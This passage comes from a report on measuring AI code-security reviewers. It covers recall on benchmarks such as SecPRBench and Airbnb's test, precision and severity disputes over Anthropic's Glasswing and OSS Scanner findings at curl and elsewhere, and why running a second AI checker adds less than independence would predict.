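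Opus 5.5's recall falls from 74% to between 47% and 55% if a developer reads only the first finding. The model filed an average of 2.6 findings per flawed change, and the one that identified the target flaw wasn't always first. The lower figure is a range because the scoring didn't always show which finding had identified the flaw.

Of the two security harnesses that Yang and colleagues tested, one raised recall and the other lowered it, and both cost far more than the general-purpose harnesses. With GPT-5.6 sol, OpenAI's Codex Security found 47.5% of the flaws, 8.3 points less than the same model in OpenAI's general coding harness, and cost $3.74 per review instead of $0.74. The general harness found 31 flaws that Codex Security missed, and for 21 of those Codex Security reported nothing. The researchers ran Codex Security as a static scan of each change, without long builds or tests and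 without delegation to other agents, so the 47.5% doesn't reflect everything the product can do.

Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points, from 73.8% to 81.5%, on the 260 cases it completed. It was the only setup to find all ten race conditions in SecPRBench. The median cost rose from $0.35 to $3.65, and the average number of findings per change rose from 2.5 to 8.4. The harness also found six flaws that no model had found in direct review, but each was in a report of 14 to 32 findings, so an engineer would have had to work through many other claims to reach it. The harnesses differed in prompts and budgets as well as design, so neither comparison isolates what caused the change.

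None of these figures measures precision. A finding that doesn't match the target flaw may describe another real flaw, because the researchers never listed every flaw in each change. Results on the repaired versions don't measure precision either, even though the scoring never found the original flaw in any of them. A finding earns credit only if it describes the target and the target is in the code, so the verdict on repaired code is always negative, even if the model wrongly reports that the flaw is still there.

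Results on the repaired versions offer some evidence that models respond to the flaw itself when they diagnose it correctly. When a model's only finding on a flawed change was correct, it reported nothing on the repaired version 44% of the time, compared with 16% when that finding was wrong.

Memorisation could also have inflated the results, since every flaw was public by the time of the test. For five models, the researchers could compare recall on flaws fixed before and after the training data ended. Recall on the later flaws was 6.5 to 9.7 points lower for four models and 2.6 points higher for GPT-6 sol, but each difference could be due to chance. Grok 4.6 and Opus 5.5 were trained on data up to June 2026, so SecPRBench has no later flaws to test them on.

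### Airbnb's own flaws

SecPRBench covers systems software, where memory errors are common. A company that runs a website has different problems, such as an internal service that fails to check whether a user may see a booking. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Airbnb engineers Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) built a test from flaws that the company had already confirmed and fixed. The flaws came from bug bounty reports, penetration tests by outside firms and reports from Airbnb's own engineers.

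Two tests relied on the fact that code contains a confirmed flaw just before the fix and no longer contains it just after. In the repository test, for each of 49 flaws, the model examined the code as it stood just before the fix. In the change-review test, it examined the change that had introduced the flaw. This test covered the 40 cases that remained after the responsible change had been identified and confirmed by hand. A finding counted if GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, judged that acting on it would have substantially mitigated the known flaw.

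| Model | Change review, 40 cases | 95% interval | Repository, 49 cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 37.5–67.1% | 61.2% | 47.2–73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 20.1–48.0% | 71.4% | 57.6–82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 8.7–32.0% | 36.7% | 24.7–50.7% |

GPT-5.5 led on change review, and Sonnet 4.6 led on repositories. All three models are older than the leaders in SecPRBench, so the percentages now matter less than the reasons for them.

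Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri recorded every run in full. On 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 returned an empty report without opening a file. Most of these changes were small, such as a one-line edit to a parameter or a new feature switch. According to the researchers, authorisation flaws are most often introduced unnoticed in such edits. In the repository test, Opus 4.7 used its tools nearly three times as often and its recall doubled, so some of its misses in change review reflect limited investigation more than limited ability.

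The prompt probably explains part of the difference. Airbnb's change-review prompt limited the model to reporting flaws that the change introduced, listed kinds of finding to leave out, and stated that missing a theoretical issue was better than adding noise. In most misses, the model reported nothing. This was true of 74% of the misses for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and 90% for Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.6 had used its tools about 25 times per change on average, so it had often investigated at length before reporting nothing. SecPRBench's main prompt called for every plausible failure, with any uncertainty stated, and Opus 5.5 almost always reported something under that prompt, even when it missed the flaw. The models and the code also differ, and neither study tested the effect of the prompt alone, but an operator who tells a reviewer to avoid noise should expect to lose some real findings.

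Some failures were not due to the prompt. In one change-review case, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 examined the same code, which let callers bypass an authorisation check. Sonnet described the code as unconventional, while GPT-5.5 correctly reported that anyone could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user. In the repository test, though, GPT-5.5 three times opened the file containing a well-known dangerous call and reported nothing. That call can let an attacker run code by supplying a crafted data file. All three models consistently missed certain kinds of flaw, including errors in business logic and known vulnerabilities in outside components.

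The repository results may overstate how many flaws the model would find in an unaided search. The prompt gave the model a fixed set of file paths to audit, which the study elsewhere calls a list of modified files. If these were the files changed by the fix, the model had a strong hint about where to look. The selection of cases may also have raised the results. The researchers had a language model, given the flaw, check that it was present in the old code and absent from the new code, and they dropped cases where the answer was unclear. For the change-review test, they also dropped flaws introduced over several changes, which are probably harder to find when reviewing a single change.

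In other ways the scoring was harsh. In one repository case, the known flaw exposed private messages through a particular endpoint (an address where a service accepts requests). Sonnet 4.6 reported eight missing authorisation checks on five related endpoints and got no credit, though all eight could be real flaws that an operator would want to know about.

### What forty cases can establish

With 40 cases, each case changes recall by 2.5 percentage points. The interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 37.5% to 67.1%, so the data are consistent with a reviewer that misses anywhere from about a third to almost two-thirds of such flaws. SecPRBench's larger sample gives a much narrower interval. Opus 5.5 found 196 of 265 flaws, which gives about 68% to 79% by the same method.

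A perfect score on a small sample is also consistent with recall well below 100%. The confidence interval starts at about 65% for Microsoft's score of seven out of seven, and at about 85% for its score of 21 out of 21 on planted flaws. These intervals account only for chance and assume that the cases are a fair sample of the flaws the operator cares about.

Comparing two models takes even more data. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri report a p-value for each of seven comparisons, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference. Because making seven comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, they lowered the usual threshold of 0.05 to 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on change review met that threshold, with a p-value of 0.001. GPT-5.5's lead over Sonnet 4.6 on change review (0.07) and Sonnet's lead on repositories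 (0.29) did not, so the change in ranking between the two tests could be largely due to chance.

Their list omits the large gap between Sonnet 4.6, which found 35 of the 49 repository flaws, and Opus 4.7, which found 18. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.0006 for that difference, so it would also have passed. A small sample can therefore separate a strong performer from a weak one, but it can't rank models with similar results.

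The number of cases needed to compare two models depends on how far apart their recalls are. Suppose an evaluator gives each model its own set of cases and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true recalls are 52.5% and 32.5%, each set needs about 95 cases. If they are 52.5% and 57.5%, each set needs about 1,550. GPT-5.5 improved by those same five points on change review after another round of work on its prompt, which meant finding two more flaws out of 40. Giving both models the same cases and counting only those where they disagree, as Yang and colleagues did, usually reduces the number needed. But few organisations have hundreds of confirmed flaws that they can trace to a single change.

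The improved figure is also uncertain because the researchers tested the revised prompt on the same 40 cases they had used to revise it. For the revision, they gave a language model the records of GPT-5.5's misses and descriptions of the missed flaws. They had no separate test set, and they warn against treating the gain as confirmed.

Recall also varies by chance from run to run. Both studies ran each model once per case, so neither can distinguish a flaw that a model always misses from one that it misses half the time.

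### What known flaws say about undiscovered ones

Recall on known flaws is an uncertain guide to how well an AI reviewer will find undiscovered ones, which are what an operator mostly wants to know about. Microsoft's MDASH found 96% of one component's past flaws, but Microsoft warns that this doesn't by itself predict that the tool will find the next ones at the same rate.

The main worry is that known flaws are easier to find than undiscovered ones. Suppose a codebase had 100 easy flaws and 100 hard ones, and past searches found 80 of the easy ones and 20 of the hard ones. An AI reviewer that finds 90% of easy flaws and 50% of hard ones would find 82 of the 100 known flaws but only 58 of the 100 undiscovered ones, because 80 of those are hard. Recall on known flaws will overstate recall on undiscovered ones whenever the same flaws are easy for the AI reviewer and for the people and tools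 that searched before it. If its strengths differ from theirs, the bias shrinks and can even reverse.

SecPRBench is biased in the other direction as a measure of recall on new changes, because every flaw in it got past the people who reviewed the original change. The flaws those reviewers caught never entered the code, so they never became CVEs or test cases. An AI reviewer that sees every proposed change will also meet those more obvious flaws, and its recall on them may well be higher. Nobody has measured how far the two biases offset each other.

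Accidental flaws also say little about how well an AI reviewer would resist someone deliberately trying to deceive it.

Evaluators can look beyond known flaws by testing whether an attacker can violate an application's security properties. *MobileCybench* (2026) does this for 13 Android applications with 495 checks, each of which detects violations of a particular property. These checks can catch flaws that nobody had anticipated, and building and running the benchmark turned up 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, most of which maintainers have confirmed. An evaluator can use such checks to credit real discoveries, but still can't calculate recall over all the flaws in an application, because when no AI reviewer triggers a check, either the property holds or every reviewer missed the way to violate it.

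## False alarms and severity in deployed systems

Precision is the share of an AI reviewer's findings that are real flaws. Suppliers often publish it as a "true-positive rate". It is easier than recall to measure on a system in daily use, because people can check each finding as it arrives and don't need a list of known flaws. But the result depends on what counts as a real flaw and which findings are included in the total.

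On 5 November 2026, the maintainers of the data-transfer program curl received 45 vulnerability reports from OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic's models scan open-source projects that have signed up. The scanner rated one flaw as medium severity and the other 44 as low. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by Daniel Stenberg, one of the maintainers, gives their verdicts on all 45 reports. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as "just bugs", meaning real mistakes that aren't security flaws, and found that three weren't bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

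The scanner's precision on this batch was 11% (5 of 45) if only vulnerabilities count as real, and 91% (41 of 45) if any genuine bug counts. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but that the scanner classified issues as vulnerabilities much too readily. He adds that curl had recently raised its threshold for low-severity flaws, so the maintainers might have accepted more of the same reports a year earlier.

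A rejection rate can also be misleading if its denominator includes reports that haven't been assessed. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, published an interim count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), before curl's maintainers had finished their assessments. It said they had decided that 19 of 34 published reports, or 56%, were not vulnerabilities. But nine of the 34 were still awaiting a verdict, so the maintainers had rejected 19 of the 25 they had assessed, or 76%. By the end they had rejected 40 of 45, or 89%.

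Duplicates, withdrawn findings and severity inflation also affect these counts. A duplicate describes a flaw that another report already covers. It may be correct, but it doesn't help a maintainer who already knows about the flaw. A withdrawn finding is one that the supplier has taken back, for any reason. Severity inflation means that the AI reviewer rates flaws as more serious than people who know the project do.

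### The May figures and the projection

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had produced 23,019 candidates and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis before triage, so the total includes hypotheses that nobody had checked.

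Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the candidates rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Anthropic projected from this that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws (62.4% of 6,202, or about 3,870) even if the model found nothing more.

The projection assumes that the 4,450 unassessed candidates resemble the assessed ones. If the firms had received a random sample, the margin of error would put the total between about 3,750 and 4,000. But Anthropic doesn't say how it chose which candidates to have assessed first. If it began with the most convincing ones, the rest will be confirmed less often. If they were confirmed at half the rate of the assessed ones, the total would be about 2,500. The projection also counts each confirmed finding as a separate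 flaw, but Anthropic later discovered that many of its findings were duplicates.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic* reports a similar figure from the same month, but with a different denominator. The firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates of all severities and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. The model had rated roughly nine in ten of the reviewed candidates high or critical, but only 27% of all candidates had those ratings. The 90.8% is therefore weak evidence of how many of the nearly 17,000 candidates rated medium or low would be confirmed.

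In May, Anthropic described the six firms as independent. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) says that it "engaged" them, so it chose them, but it doesn't state who pays them or on what terms. It also chose the findings they assessed. The firms reproduce each issue, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write the report that goes to the maintainer. In the May assessments they rejected 165 candidates and lowered the severity of 493 others, so they weren't simply approving whatever they received. But a security firm doesn't have to maintain the code afterwards, and its idea of a real vulnerability may differ from the maintainer's.

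### The ledger in November

By 2 November the dashboard showed 37,966 candidates. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, a true-positive rate of 94.2%. Precision over all candidates could range from about 16%, if none of the unreviewed 83% are real, to 99%, if all of them are. Neither extreme is plausible, but the 94.2% rate can narrow that range only if the reviewed candidates are typical of the rest.

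Anthropic's definition of a true positive is also broad. It includes previously reported flaws and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because, for example, the affected code is hard to reach or the attack falls outside the project's threat model. Under this definition, a firm could count many of curl's 36 "just bugs" as true positives. Anthropic says it relies on the firms' verdicts because it learns what maintainers think only later. It calls the number of true positives "only one proxy for impact" and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to appear.

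The disclosure ledger covers a different set of findings, those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a hash and shows more detail as disclosure proceeds. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 1,654 marked as duplicates, 419 as withdrawn and 217 as fixed. A table in the same post gives 1,670 duplicates, which makes almost no difference. Without the duplicates and withdrawals, 5,276 entries remain. The percentages below are calculated from these counts, and neither Anthropic nor VulnCheck published them.

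| Treatment of duplicates and withdrawals | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates count as valid, withdrawals as errors | 6,930 of 7,349 | 94.3% |
| Duplicates left out, withdrawals count as errors | 5,276 of 5,695 | 92.6% |
| Both count as errors | 5,276 of 7,349 | 71.8% |

None of these figures measures precision. A withdrawn finding may still be true, because Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn if it retracts the finding, learns that the issue was already known, or edits the details, which creates a new hash and a new entry. The remaining entries may also include false findings. Of the 5,087 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, it had sent 3,225 directly, without a check by one of the firms, and it warns that these may contain false positives. Candidates that the firms rejected presumably never reached the ledger. The 94.3% in the table is close to Anthropic's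 94.2% only by coincidence.

Press reports have confused these groups. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) describes the 5,276 remaining entries as validated. Anthropic had reported 4,866 of these entries but not marked them as fixed. Poireault says they are almost 13% of the 5,276, but they are 92% of that group and 13% of the 37,966 candidates.

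In the ledger, "duplicate" means that a finding describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's findings. For example, one faulty length check can cause crashes in several places, and the AI reviewer may file a report for each. Anthropic found so many duplicates among the findings it had already reported that some of its totals were lower in November than in October. On 8 October it said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports, but its November count of direct reports was 3,225. The drop is close to the number of duplicates in the ledger, which suggests that most of the duplicates had gone to maintainers without outside review. A maintainer who has to read several long reports before realising that they describe the same bug can reasonably count the extra ones as errors.

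### What VulnCheck's criticism gets right

Garrity argues that the evidence doesn't support Anthropic's claims for Project Glasswing. He writes that between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 and withdrawals from 245 to 419, yet the claimed true-positive rate went up. He suspects that Anthropic doesn't update the rate to reflect what happens to findings in the ledger. He also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had exploited only two.

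*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), written for the German site KIberblick, compares these claims with Anthropic's dashboard. KIberblick runs its own AI vulnerability scanner. Cornelißen agrees that Garrity copied the numbers correctly but thinks he misreads some of them. The dashboard lists 629 flaws as patched by maintainers, whereas 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed". The true-positive rate covers only the findings that the firms reviewed, about 17% of the total.

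Cornelißen is right about the fixes. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard in September. By that count, maintainers had patched 208 more by November, not 15. But Garrity also noted that Anthropic's ledger showed only 202 fixes in September. The gap between the two public counts has since grown from 219 to 412, which makes the larger count hard for an outsider to verify.

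Under Anthropic's definitions, the duplicates in the ledger repeat Anthropic's own findings, and findings that repeat a known issue count as withdrawn. Garrity is therefore also wrong to take the duplicates as evidence that other people are finding the flaws first while Anthropic's findings wait for review. In September he identified 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence of the delay.

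His complaint about the true-positive rate is partly right. The rate can rise along with duplicates without contradiction, because its definition counts duplicates as true. But it records only the firms' verdicts and doesn't fall when a maintainer later rejects a finding that a firm had confirmed, so it is a poor guide to how many reports an operator would accept. The small number of exploited flaws is almost no evidence about precision, because a flaw can be real and serious without ever being exploited, and the purpose of finding it early is to prevent exploitation.

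### Severity inflation

The May figures already showed inflated severity ratings. Of the 1,587 flaws that the model rated high or critical and the assessors found to be real, only 69% kept that rating. The November dashboard compares Claude's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings and seems to show near-perfect agreement. Claude rated 1,430 of them high or critical, and the firms rated 96% of those high or critical too.

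Some of that improvement may be real, but the comparison covers only findings in the ledger. Anthropic prioritises reporting critical and high-severity flaws, so a finding that a firm has downgraded is less likely to reach the ledger and count as a disagreement. Even with this selection in Claude's favour, the firms agreed with only 170 of its 302 critical ratings. They lowered 110 to high and 22 to medium or low. Where Claude and the firms disagreed, the firm's rating was lower three times as often as it was higher.

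In September Garrity compared severity ratings for the ledger findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. These findings are a selective sample, because a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory and many findings never get one. Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see when it assigns a rating. That is a fair explanation, but an operator who buys a scanner may also have unwritten rules and should expect a similar gap.

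Inflated ratings make it harder to decide what to fix first. If nine in ten flaws are rated high or critical, the rating hardly separates them. Severity will also affect deadlines under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if they are high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, or when a patch is released, if sooner. An inflated rating could give a maintainer 15 fewer days before details are published, although Anthropic says it will generally defer to the maintainer when they disagree.

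The scanner rated nearly all of the 45 curl reports low severity, but it misclassified many ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. A comparison of severity ratings would miss this error if it included only findings that both sides accept as vulnerabilities.

### Why results differ between projects

Other recipients have had better results than curl. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false-positive rate better than human testers'.

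Anthropic relayed both accounts, and precision can't be calculated from either. The 271 flaws are credible evidence because Mozilla, which owns the code, thought them worth fixing. But the count leaves out any findings that Mozilla's engineers rejected, so it would be the same whether they had looked at 300 reports or 3,000. Cloudflare's team compared the AI's false positive rate with the human rate, but Anthropic gives neither figure. "Bugs" may also be a broader category than vulnerabilities, as it was at curl.

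In May 2026 someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's code and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, says that after several hours of work the security team accepted one, with low severity. Three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already covered, and the fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. Five findings are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern matches the larger batch in November.

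One reason for such differences is how many flaws are left to find. Suppose an AI reviewer finds half of a project's undiscovered flaws and files five false reports per scan. If the project has 100 undiscovered flaws, 50 of the reviewer's 55 findings are real, a precision of 91%. If the project has four, only two of seven findings are real, and precision falls to 29% even though the reviewer is equally good. Curl is probably closer to the second project. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, its maintainers had merged between 200 and 300 fixes prompted by other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security. Stenberg notes that the first tools had easier bugs to find. He saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than its predecessors, though he was judging from a single codebase.

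Projects also differ in which bugs they count as vulnerabilities. A browser has to treat every web page as hostile, so a memory error that a page can trigger is usually a security problem. Much of curl's code is a library that other programs call, and some dangerous behaviour occurs only if the calling program's developer ignores the documentation. Stenberg says AI models now find strange combinations of options that do something unexpected but are unlikely to be used by anyone. A security firm might reproduce such a bug and count it as valid, while curl's maintainers would see no risk to users.

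The mix of severities also matters. Before launching OSS Scanner, Anthropic had penetration testers assess 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version, covering 48 projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's disclosure criteria, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Precision was therefore 99% if duplicates count as valid and 88% if they don't. Curl's batch had no findings rated high or critical, so the two results don't contradict each other. The test covered the most important findings, but an operator who also receives low-severity reports shouldn't expect 99% of those to be valid.

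The curl project rarely rates a vulnerability as serious. According to Help Net Security's interview with Stenberg, *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder* (2025), only two of about eighty vulnerabilities confirmed over roughly the previous five years were rated higher than medium. Most incoming reports at that time described no security problem. AI-generated reports have since become far more accurate. Stenberg says that invented flaws have almost disappeared since the spring of 2026, and that the project now struggles with the volume of good reports. Even a detailed report of a real bug is a false alarm if the bug is not a vulnerability.

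### OSS Scanner moves triage to maintainers

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October 2026 because its own review could not keep up. By then it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The scanner sends its findings straight to maintainers "without human review or triage" (Anthropic, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*).

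Projects have to apply for the service, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports. Maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, which could reduce the disagreements seen at curl. Unvalidated findings have no mandatory 90-day disclosure deadline, and a project can pause the reports or leave. Anthropic acknowledges that reports may overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong.

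Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly valued working exploits, which let an engineer verify a flaw right away. Stenberg also found the reproducers useful, but he complained that the reports were far too long and said curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial.

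The service also affects how much the firms' published true-positive rate covers. The rate excludes reports that go directly to maintainers, so as more findings go that way, it describes a smaller share of what maintainers receive. Only the maintainers can supply verdicts on the direct reports. Curl's verdicts are unusually easy to check because, since 26 October, the project has asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports as public GitHub issues, where outsiders can dispute its assessments.

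### Why few fixes don't mean few real flaws

VulnCheck's 217 fixes are 0.6% of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates. But maintainers can't act on a private finding until they receive it, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087. Maintainers had fixed 12% of the reported findings, based on the Anthropic dashboard's count of 629 patches. The share was about 6% in May, when the dashboard listed 97 patches for 1,596 disclosed flaws, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

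Even 12% is low, but a report without a patch may be false, unimportant or still waiting for attention. There is good evidence of a backlog. In May several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg had to verify each claim and assess its importance. If the vulnerability was real, he also had to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and prepare an advisory. In March, according to the Atlantic Council, the Linux Foundation had announced $12.5 million in grants for this kind of work, with money from Anthropic, OpenAI and other technology companies.

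Companies repairing their own code have moved faster. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta. It says open-source fixes are slower largely because they usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The model and the code also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the view that repair capacity limits the number of fixes.

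A high fix rate also would not prove high precision. Curl's maintainers had dealt with all but eleven of the bugs in the November batch when Stenberg wrote about it, but they had accepted only five as vulnerabilities. Counting patches would give the scanner about thirty successes. To measure precision, an evaluator should exclude pending reports and calculate the share of assessed reports that the maintainers accepted as new vulnerabilities.

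## When a second checker adds information

An operator who knows that an AI reviewer misses flaws and raises false alarms may decide to run a second one, or to run the same one again. Whether this helps depends on how the second checker does on the cases that the first got wrong. Three properties are easily confused here:

- **Repeatability** means that the same tool gives the same answer when it examines the same code again.
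- **Agreement** means that different tools give the same answer.
- **Independence of errors** means that learning that one checker missed a flaw doesn't change the chance that the other missed it. The chance that both miss it is then the product of their separate miss rates.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and tool A always finds flaws 1 to 50. The operator can add one of three other tools. B always finds flaws 51 to 100, C always finds the same 50 as A, and D has an independent 50% chance of finding each flaw on every run. Each tool has a recall of about 50%.

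| Tool added to A | Repeatable | Flaws on which it agrees with A | Errors independent of A's | Found by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | 0 | No | 100 |
| C | Yes | 100 | No | 50 |
| D | No | About 50 | Yes | About 75 |

B is the most useful addition even though it never agrees with A, while C always agrees with A and adds nothing. D is the only tool whose errors are independent of A's, and also the only one that isn't repeatable. Agreement doesn't guarantee repeatability, since two products that resell the output of the same erratic model will agree with each other even as their results change from day to day.

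An answer can be wrong even when several tools agree on it and repeat it on every run. Snyk (2026), which sells a conventional code scanner, ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small JavaScript applications. One application had a function that looked like a database query but only printed the query's text and returned an empty list. All 25 runs reported SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, although there was no database to attack. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk considers probably real. Snyk's own scanner, which gives the same output on every run, missed it.

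### Contrast Security's tests

The most widely quoted figures on repeatability and agreement come from *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, which Contrast Security published in May 2026. Contrast sells software that monitors and protects running applications. Its product page, *Mythos finds the flaw. Contrast stops the exploit*, warns customers that answering AI attacks with more AI scanning creates "a bigger operating problem". So the company stood to gain from a poor result for AI scanners.

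Contrast ran three tools on a 50,000-line Java application: a plain scan with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a scan with the same model that gave each class of flaw its own agent, and the beta version of Claude Security, running on Claude Opus 4.7. Together they reported 59 distinct findings. Only three of these (5%) appeared in all three tools' results, and 42 appeared in only one tool's.

The 5% three-way agreement is less striking than it looks because the multi-agent tool returned only eight findings, so agreement could not have exceeded 14%. The published counts are also inconsistent. The tools returned 36, 8 and 19 findings, 63 in total, but 59 distinct findings with the reported overlap would require 79. Contrast may have counted agreement on different runs or split some findings in two, and it doesn't explain how it matched findings.

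To measure repeatability, Contrast ran scanners three times on the same code. The plain scan returned similar totals each time (45, 47 and 47 findings), but only 6 of roughly 35 distinct findings, or 17%, appeared in all three runs. An operator who looked only at the totals would have missed this variation. For the scanner on Opus 4.7, which SC Media identifies as Claude Security, 7 of roughly 28 distinct findings, or 25%, appeared in all three runs. Both counts of distinct findings are smaller than the number of findings in some single runs, so Contrast must have merged similar findings. A different merging rule would change the percentages.

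Requiring a finding to appear in every run is also a strict standard, and it gets stricter with each run added. About half of the plain scan's distinct findings appeared in only one of the three runs, about a third appeared in two, and the rest appeared in all three. On average, a finding appeared in 1.7 runs, and a single run produced a little over half of the combined findings.

In Snyk's test, 134 of the 158 findings that matched its scanner's results appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that didn't match, only 22 appeared in all five and 80 appeared once. Rerunning a model therefore mostly added findings that Snyk's scanner didn't support. Some of those may be real, because the scanner can miss vulnerabilities too. An engineer has some reason to be more suspicious of a finding that appears once, but the imaginary SQL injection shows that appearing in every run is little assurance that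 a finding is real.

Results still vary between runs with stronger models. Tenable, a security vendor that sells conventional scanners, tested the model used in Project Glasswing. It reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that the number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs.

Contrast's cost figures come from a different experiment, a plain scan of a 1.8-million-line application. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 in model use and returned 3,560 findings. Contrast assumed that an engineer who costs $72 an hour would spend half an hour on each finding, which puts the cost of triage at about $128,000. This is an estimate, since nobody triaged all 3,560. Triaging only the 1,000 findings rated high severity would cost $36,000 at the same rate, but the operator would be relying on ratings that Contrast found inconsistent.

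Contrast says that most of the findings were noise but doesn't give a count. In one example, the scanner reported a critical SQL injection because the code inserted a value into a query as plain text, but the value was a constant written in the program, so no attacker could change it. The application had been through years of scanning, penetration tests and bug bounties, so, like curl, it probably had few easy flaws left.

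Even so, the triage estimate explains why operators want a second checker to shorten the list. Keeping only the findings that every tool reports is a poor way to do this, because it can discard real flaws. In the 50,000-line application, the two clearest real flaws were an authorisation bypass and a flaw that let users reach other people's records by changing an identifier. The multi-agent tool and Claude Security found both, but the plain scan missed them.

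### What eight models missed together

SecPRBench, the benchmark of 265 historical flaws, shows how much several reviewers gain by pooling their findings. The eight models missed between 22% and 68% of the flaws. If their errors were independent, multiplying the eight miss rates would give the share that all of them missed:

0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 × 0.260 × 0.408 × 0.442 × 0.445 × 0.675 ≈ 0.000185

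Multiplied by 265, this predicts about 0.05 flaws that no model found. Yang and colleagues counted 23.

| Models combined | Missed by all, if errors were independent | Missed by all, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 | 3.5 | 27 |
| The same three and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9 | 24 |
| All eight | 0.05 | 23 |

Grok 4.6 alone found 207 flaws. Adding two more models raised the total to 238, but adding another five raised it only to 242. The three models together produced an average of 9.8 findings per flawed change, compared with 3.1 for Grok alone. An engineer would therefore have to read about 57 extra findings, including duplicates, for each extra flaw. Every change in this comparison contains a known flaw, so the ratio would probably be worse on ordinary changes.

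This pattern can arise because some flaws are hard for every model, even if the models never influence one another. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and each tool misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each tool then misses 50% overall. If their misses were independent, two tools would both miss 25% of flaws. Instead, they both miss 1% of the easy flaws and 81% of the hard ones, which is 41% of the total. Eight such tools would all miss about 22% of flaws, compared with 0.4% under independence.

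For two tools that have the same miss rate *m* on any given flaw, the general rule is

share missed by both = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m* across flaws.

In the example, this is 0.25 + 0.16. The more flaws differ in difficulty, the less a second tool adds, even if chance alone decides which tool misses a particular flaw.

Some flaws are hard for every model because the code doesn't contain the information needed to recognise them. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found that all three models in their Airbnb test consistently missed leaks of data fields that only the company knew to be sensitive. The models also missed known vulnerabilities in outside components, which a reviewer can find only by comparing version numbers with a vulnerability database. Another model that reads the same files is unlikely to catch either kind of flaw, but a much simpler program with access to the database could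 catch the known vulnerabilities.

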